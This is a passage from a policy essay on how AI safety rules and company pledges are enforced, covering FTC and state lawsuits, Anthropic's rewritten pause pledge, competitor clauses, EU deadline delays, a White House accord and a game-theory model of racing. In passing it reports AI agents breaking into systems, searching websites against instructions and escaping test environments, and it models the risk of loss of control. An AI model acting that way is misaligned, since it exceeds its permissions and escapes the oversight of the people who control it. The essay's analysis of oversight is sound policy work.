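ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But for a first breach of the general ban on deception, the agency usually has to obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company then violates that order, as happened with Facebook. A large fine could therefore take years, but an order could bind a company nationwide much sooner.

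The agency's power to act against unfair practices may be harder to use. It has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. An AI agent that searches a public website against instructions may be alarming without injuring any consumer.

### Broad reach and late action

The main advantage of general law is that legislators don't have to predict what will go wrong. Bonta could sue over the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for a new definition of an incident. General law also applies regardless of a model's training compute, its developer's revenue or whether the model is on the market, so a start-up testing a small but dangerous model can be sued for nuisance just as OpenAI can.

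This flexibility makes it hard for developers to tell what the law requires. At his press conference, Bonta summarized the rule as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards", according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, but an engineer still has to decide which safeguards are proper. When Bonta was asked in 2025 how OpenAI should make ChatGPT safer for children, he answered, "We leave it to them for the how," as The San Francisco Standard reported in *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

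That approach is reasonable when companies know more than officials, and uncertainty may lead careful developers to leave a wider safety margin. But a developer could spend heavily on the wrong precaution and only find out in court years later. Judges also already know that a test failed when they examine it, and this hindsight can make almost any break-in look foreseeable.

General law is slow as well. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000 under California's nuisance law, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Few cases take that long, but frontier developers replace their models within months. By the time a court decides what was wrong with OpenAI's July tests, the company will probably be testing different systems.

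A temporary injunction is faster, and a nuisance order can prevent future harm as well as address past harm. But a judge needs convincing evidence to restrain a company before trial, and for a new danger that evidence often comes from an accident. General law therefore works reasonably well against repeated failures like the ones California alleges, where the first break-in gives a court grounds to prevent the next. It offers much less protection when the first failure is catastrophic.

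## Credibility: whether the consequence will be imposed

California sued OpenAI because Attorney General Rob Bonta decided to, and another attorney general might not have. Fines, withdrawals and pauses also depend on someone being willing to impose them.

Companies and legislators choose consequences in advance, when doing so requires little sacrifice. Imposing one later may mean halting a training run while a rival catches up, or withdrawing a model that hospitals use. A consequence is credible if the body responsible for imposing it would still have reason to do so in those circumstances. A developer that expects the body to back down has little reason to obey the rule.

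### Threats and second thoughts

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who makes a threat would rather not carry it out, because punishing usually hurts the punisher too, so the other side has reason to doubt the threat. One remedy Schelling discussed is to give up the freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it.

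Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a well-meaning government can have the same trouble with its own plans. In one example, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so its policy is not to build flood defences there. People build houses anyway because they expect the government to protect them. Once the houses exist, the defences are worth building, so the government builds them.

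A government might similarly announce that it will withdraw any model released without a required test. A developer skips the test, and within a month banks, hospitals and much of the civil service are using the model. Withdrawal would now hurt all of them, so officials negotiate instead. A developer that foresees this has a reason to sign up as many important customers as it can before anyone objects.

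Doubts about whether a fine will be imposed lower the expected penalty. Suppose a breach would earn a company $500 million, and the authorities have a 34% chance of proving it. A $1.5 billion fine is then just large enough to deter the company, because the expected penalty is $510 million. If the authorities would impose the fine for only half of the breaches they prove, the expected penalty falls to $255 million.

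Enforcers have a reason to carry out an expensive threat if other companies are watching. Suppose withdrawing a model causes $200 million of disruption but prevents ten later breaches that would each do $30 million of harm. The withdrawal prevents more harm than it causes, $300 million against $200 million, but the official who takes the blame for the disruption may have left office before the benefits arrive.

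### Four remedies and their cost in flexibility

Each remedy in the table makes backing down harder or less tempting.

| Remedy | Example | Why it helps | What it costs in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic consequence | American banking law's fixed steps as capital falls | Officials can't put off the decision | The consequence applies even when it does more harm than good |
| Independent decider | A central bank that sets interest rates | The decider doesn't lose the sales or votes | A bad decision is hard to overrule, and the decider may know less |
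| Public record of exceptions | The Bank of England's letters about inflation | Each exception embarrasses whoever makes it | Very little, so a determined decider can still make exceptions |
| Milder sanction | A ban on signing up new customers | Officials lose less by imposing it | It may not stop a company with a great deal to gain |

The euro area's budget rules show that a consequence may not be imposed even when the condition for it is a clear number. Countries with deficits above 3% of national income could face fines. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, and EU finance ministers put the procedure against them on hold. The EU later made fines harder for ministers to block. But when Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the Commission proposed a fine of zero and the ministers accepted it. The ministers were judging colleagues whose votes they might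 later need, and a fine would have increased the deficit of the country that had to pay it.

The Bank of England's rule is much less rigid. Whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do. Inflation still passed 11% in 2022, but the letters let the Bank respond to an unusual shock while admitting that it had missed its target.

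A frontier developer could combine these remedies. A small first step, such as stopping one job, could be automatic. Someone outside the company could decide on exceptions to the larger steps and publish the reasons. The company would still have some room for judgment, but it couldn't exempt itself in private.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, seemed to leave the company no easy way to back out. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy required whatever protections would keep the risk acceptable, regardless of what other developers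 were doing.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the company had to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was a set of protections for models that could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic could protect existing models with equivalent interim measures, and it expected that stronger restrictions, such as deleting a model's weights, would rarely be necessary.

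The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The latest version we found, 3.4, took effect in July.

| Version | Situation | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model in training needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The safety measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
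| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | It will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Cases that the specific commitments don't cover | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also promises a delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the catastrophic risk. The delay would last until Anthropic's own protections were at least as good as theirs.

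A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. The ability to help make a biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise of delay. In a close race, no developer is likely to have clear evidence that the others are far behind, so the commitment to delay would rarely apply when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

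Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could not rule out a high risk, but they did not establish one either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the highest safety levels might require protections that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a study in which RAND, an American research institute, called the strongest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

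These reasons stemmed from a collective action problem, in which each party acting on its own produces a result that is bad for all of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

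The ambiguity argument supports rewriting the thresholds but not dropping the pause. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. Ambiguity therefore made the pledge harder to keep, but not impossible to apply. The argument about competitors is stronger, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before anyone had tested it.

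Critics mostly objected to the loss of trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. But it concedes that outsiders could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replying to the essay on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company in this way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some outsiders now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

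Both sides have a point. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it probably didn't violate the policy's text. But people decided whether to work for the company or trust it partly based on what its staff told them about that text. A pledge that its maker can revise is credible only if revising it has serious consequences for the maker, and the February change showed that Anthropic was willing to accept them.

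The old pledge also created pressure to find that no model had reached a threshold, as Holden Karnofsky described. When a consequence is too painful to impose, it can distort the evidence about whether a threshold has been reached, as well as the final decision.

The new policy relies more on public records and outside review. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps goals online after the company completes or changes them. For example, the company aimed to build a better internal method for finding jailbreaks by January 2027, and recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. Outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their disagreements. These measures make it harder for the company to back away from its goals unnoticed, but they don't let anyone outside the company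 stop a training run.

### Clauses about competitors

Even the 2025 policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

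OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

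The argument for these clauses is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, so a second one may add little danger. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each model can escape separately. Suppose five developers each release a model with a 1% chance of escaping and doing catastrophic damage. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its model added only about one percentage point.

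These clauses also affect legal penalties, because a large developer whose published framework contains one may be able to relax a safeguard without breaking SB 53. That makes OpenAI's requirement to announce the change valuable, since it at least lets competitors and officials dispute the claim that another developer acted first.

### Evidence that companies will stop

Companies did restrain themselves in 2026, at some cost. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work several times, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote of "costly delays" and said no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week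 postponement.

The timing makes this good evidence. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have picked a different time. Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This consequence is automatic, and it is fairly credible because it is modest.

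Reputation may help explain why companies bear such costs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is hardly neutral, but competition for scarce researchers could plausibly work this way.

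But this evidence doesn't show that a company would stop while its rivals sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced investigations after the summer's break-ins and slowed some of their work, so neither risked falling as far behind as it would have by stopping alone. The companies also chose when to stop and for how long. Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no test for this and no outsider who would decide. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the company would reach that conclusion and then act on it.

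### European deadlines and American pressure

Governments can also postpone rules before they take effect. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

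According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators justified the extension by citing the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. These are good reasons, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. The Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. The new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, but the old date was also fixed, and legislators still moved it.

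Postponing a deadline rewards companies that waited to comply. Suppose compliance costs a company €4 million a year, and being unprepared at the deadline would cost it an extra €6 million. If legislators postpone the deadline by a year, a company that waited saves €4 million. Waiting therefore pays if the company puts the chance of postponement above 60%. Few companies would have put it that high before 2026, but more might for the next deadline.

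The amending law also gives companies a reason to launch early, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

This was only a partial retreat, though. The same law also added two prohibitions, gave the AI Office powers to inspect certain AI systems, and allowed periodic penalty payments. The Commission's power to fine the developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

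American pressure may be a greater threat to the use of that power. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X under the EU's law on online platforms, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. Neither step concerned the AI Act, but a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring similar retaliation. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so it would have to deal with the consequences for European exporters. A separate AI regulator could more easily ignore those consequences.

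The pressure has not stopped the Commission so far. It fined X despite earlier threats and has been considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government would also find it harder to call those cases an attack on American business while American authorities are investigating the same companies.

### Federal action against state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The administration then tried other methods. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* includes a plan to revise federal funding according to how a state treats AI. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order that, among other things, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI safety laws in court. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the order as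 aimed at blocking such laws.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 is still in force. But the federal government can make enforcing it more expensive. The state can collect at most $1 million for a violation, and it might risk losing far more in federal grants. Developers may also delay spending on compliance if they expect a court to strike the law down or Congress to preempt it.

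The states have not been very intimidated. Illinois passed its law after the order, Bonta sued OpenAI, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress for immediate action on large AI models. Federal policy can also change. To protect AI innovation, the 2025 plan called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's actions, yet by the following summer the commission had opened an inquiry into the leading developers.

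Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If several states can act, a developer has to expect that at least one will. Under a single national rule, enforcement everywhere would depend on whichever administration was in office, though other companies may prefer such a rule because it would be simpler to follow.

### When following guidance becomes a defence

Regulators may also soften a strict rule in how they enforce it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British data protection and financial services rules that require companies to achieve certain results. Under these rules as written, the reason for a failure hardly matters. But the regulators' enforcement policies state or imply that if a company followed their published guidance, it will usually only have to put the problem right for the future.

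A reasonable argument for this is that even a good system of precautions can't prevent every failure, and a regulator would struggle to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. Companies also have more reason to follow guidance if doing so protects them. Reed and colleagues conclude that in practice the duty becomes something like due diligence, which is a higher standard than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

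The habit is riskier for frontier AI because guidance can go out of date in months. A developer might fully follow last year's advice on test environments even though its newest model can escape from them. Britain's data protection regulator keeps the right to use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases, and AI regulators should probably do the same. Amodei takes a stricter position on private lawsuits, and thezvi quotes him with approval: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability."

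### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on what their models can do and whether the models break into other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
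- an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. The accord therefore has requirements and a promise of evidence, but no penalty. Each company's own board decides whether the company has done enough.

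The companies' record on their 2023 promises to the White House, which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored, is not very encouraging.

Congress could make the new accord binding by turning it into law. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators would have to add deadlines, standards for auditors and a penalty, which are the parts most likely to cause disagreement.

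Existing law might be enough to enforce some of the promises. The signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If one of them told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could treat the statement as deception. Investors in a listed company might also sue if the false statement cost them money. But a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the audit accurately would be fairly safe.

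The government could also require the four layers in its contracts. A company that lacked them could lose the contract, and one that knowingly lied about them to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. This would bind only companies that wanted federal contracts, and these threats would be less credible if the armed forces came to depend on a particular model.

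### Why developers ask for coordinated limits

A simple model of two rival developers shows why companies might sincerely ask governments to slow them down. The figures are invented, and show each company's profit in billions of dollars after subtracting its share of the expected damage from accidents.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
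| **A races** | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A earns $2 billion more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn $2 billion each, although each would earn $6 billion if both slowed down. Promising to slow down doesn't solve this, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

An expected penalty of more than $2 billion for racing would change this. The actual penalty would have to exceed $4 billion if an inspector had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, and $20 billion if the chance were 10%. An agreement on pacing thus needs good inspection as well as heavy penalties.

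Without an outside enforcer, the obvious punishment for cheating is for the rival to race too. That threat is credible, since B earns 2 by racing against a cheat and nothing by staying slow. But carrying it out restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and it may come too late if the cheat has already gained a permanent lead.

Competition law is another reason for companies to involve the government. Rivals who privately agree to hold back their products risk prosecution as a cartel, even if their motive is safety. A statute could permit the agreement and penalize companies that break it. The statute could also protect today's leading companies from newer competitors, so legislators should be suspicious of limits that fall mainly on companies trying to catch up.

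Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Thezvi supports much of the plan but objects that reports and audits will have no "teeth" unless someone can reject a bad one. Anthropic has promised more detail, and its October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

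An agreement between countries would be harder to enforce because no court could reliably fine the United States or China. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30%. Canada, which was far over its limit, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing, and never faced the penalty.

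The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, had a more credible consequence. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. The members gave up little by doing this, because they were already phasing those chemicals out, and the restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join or that cheated, along the lines Belfield proposed. But a country that withheld chips would lose a large and profitable export, so its threat to withhold them would be harder to believe.
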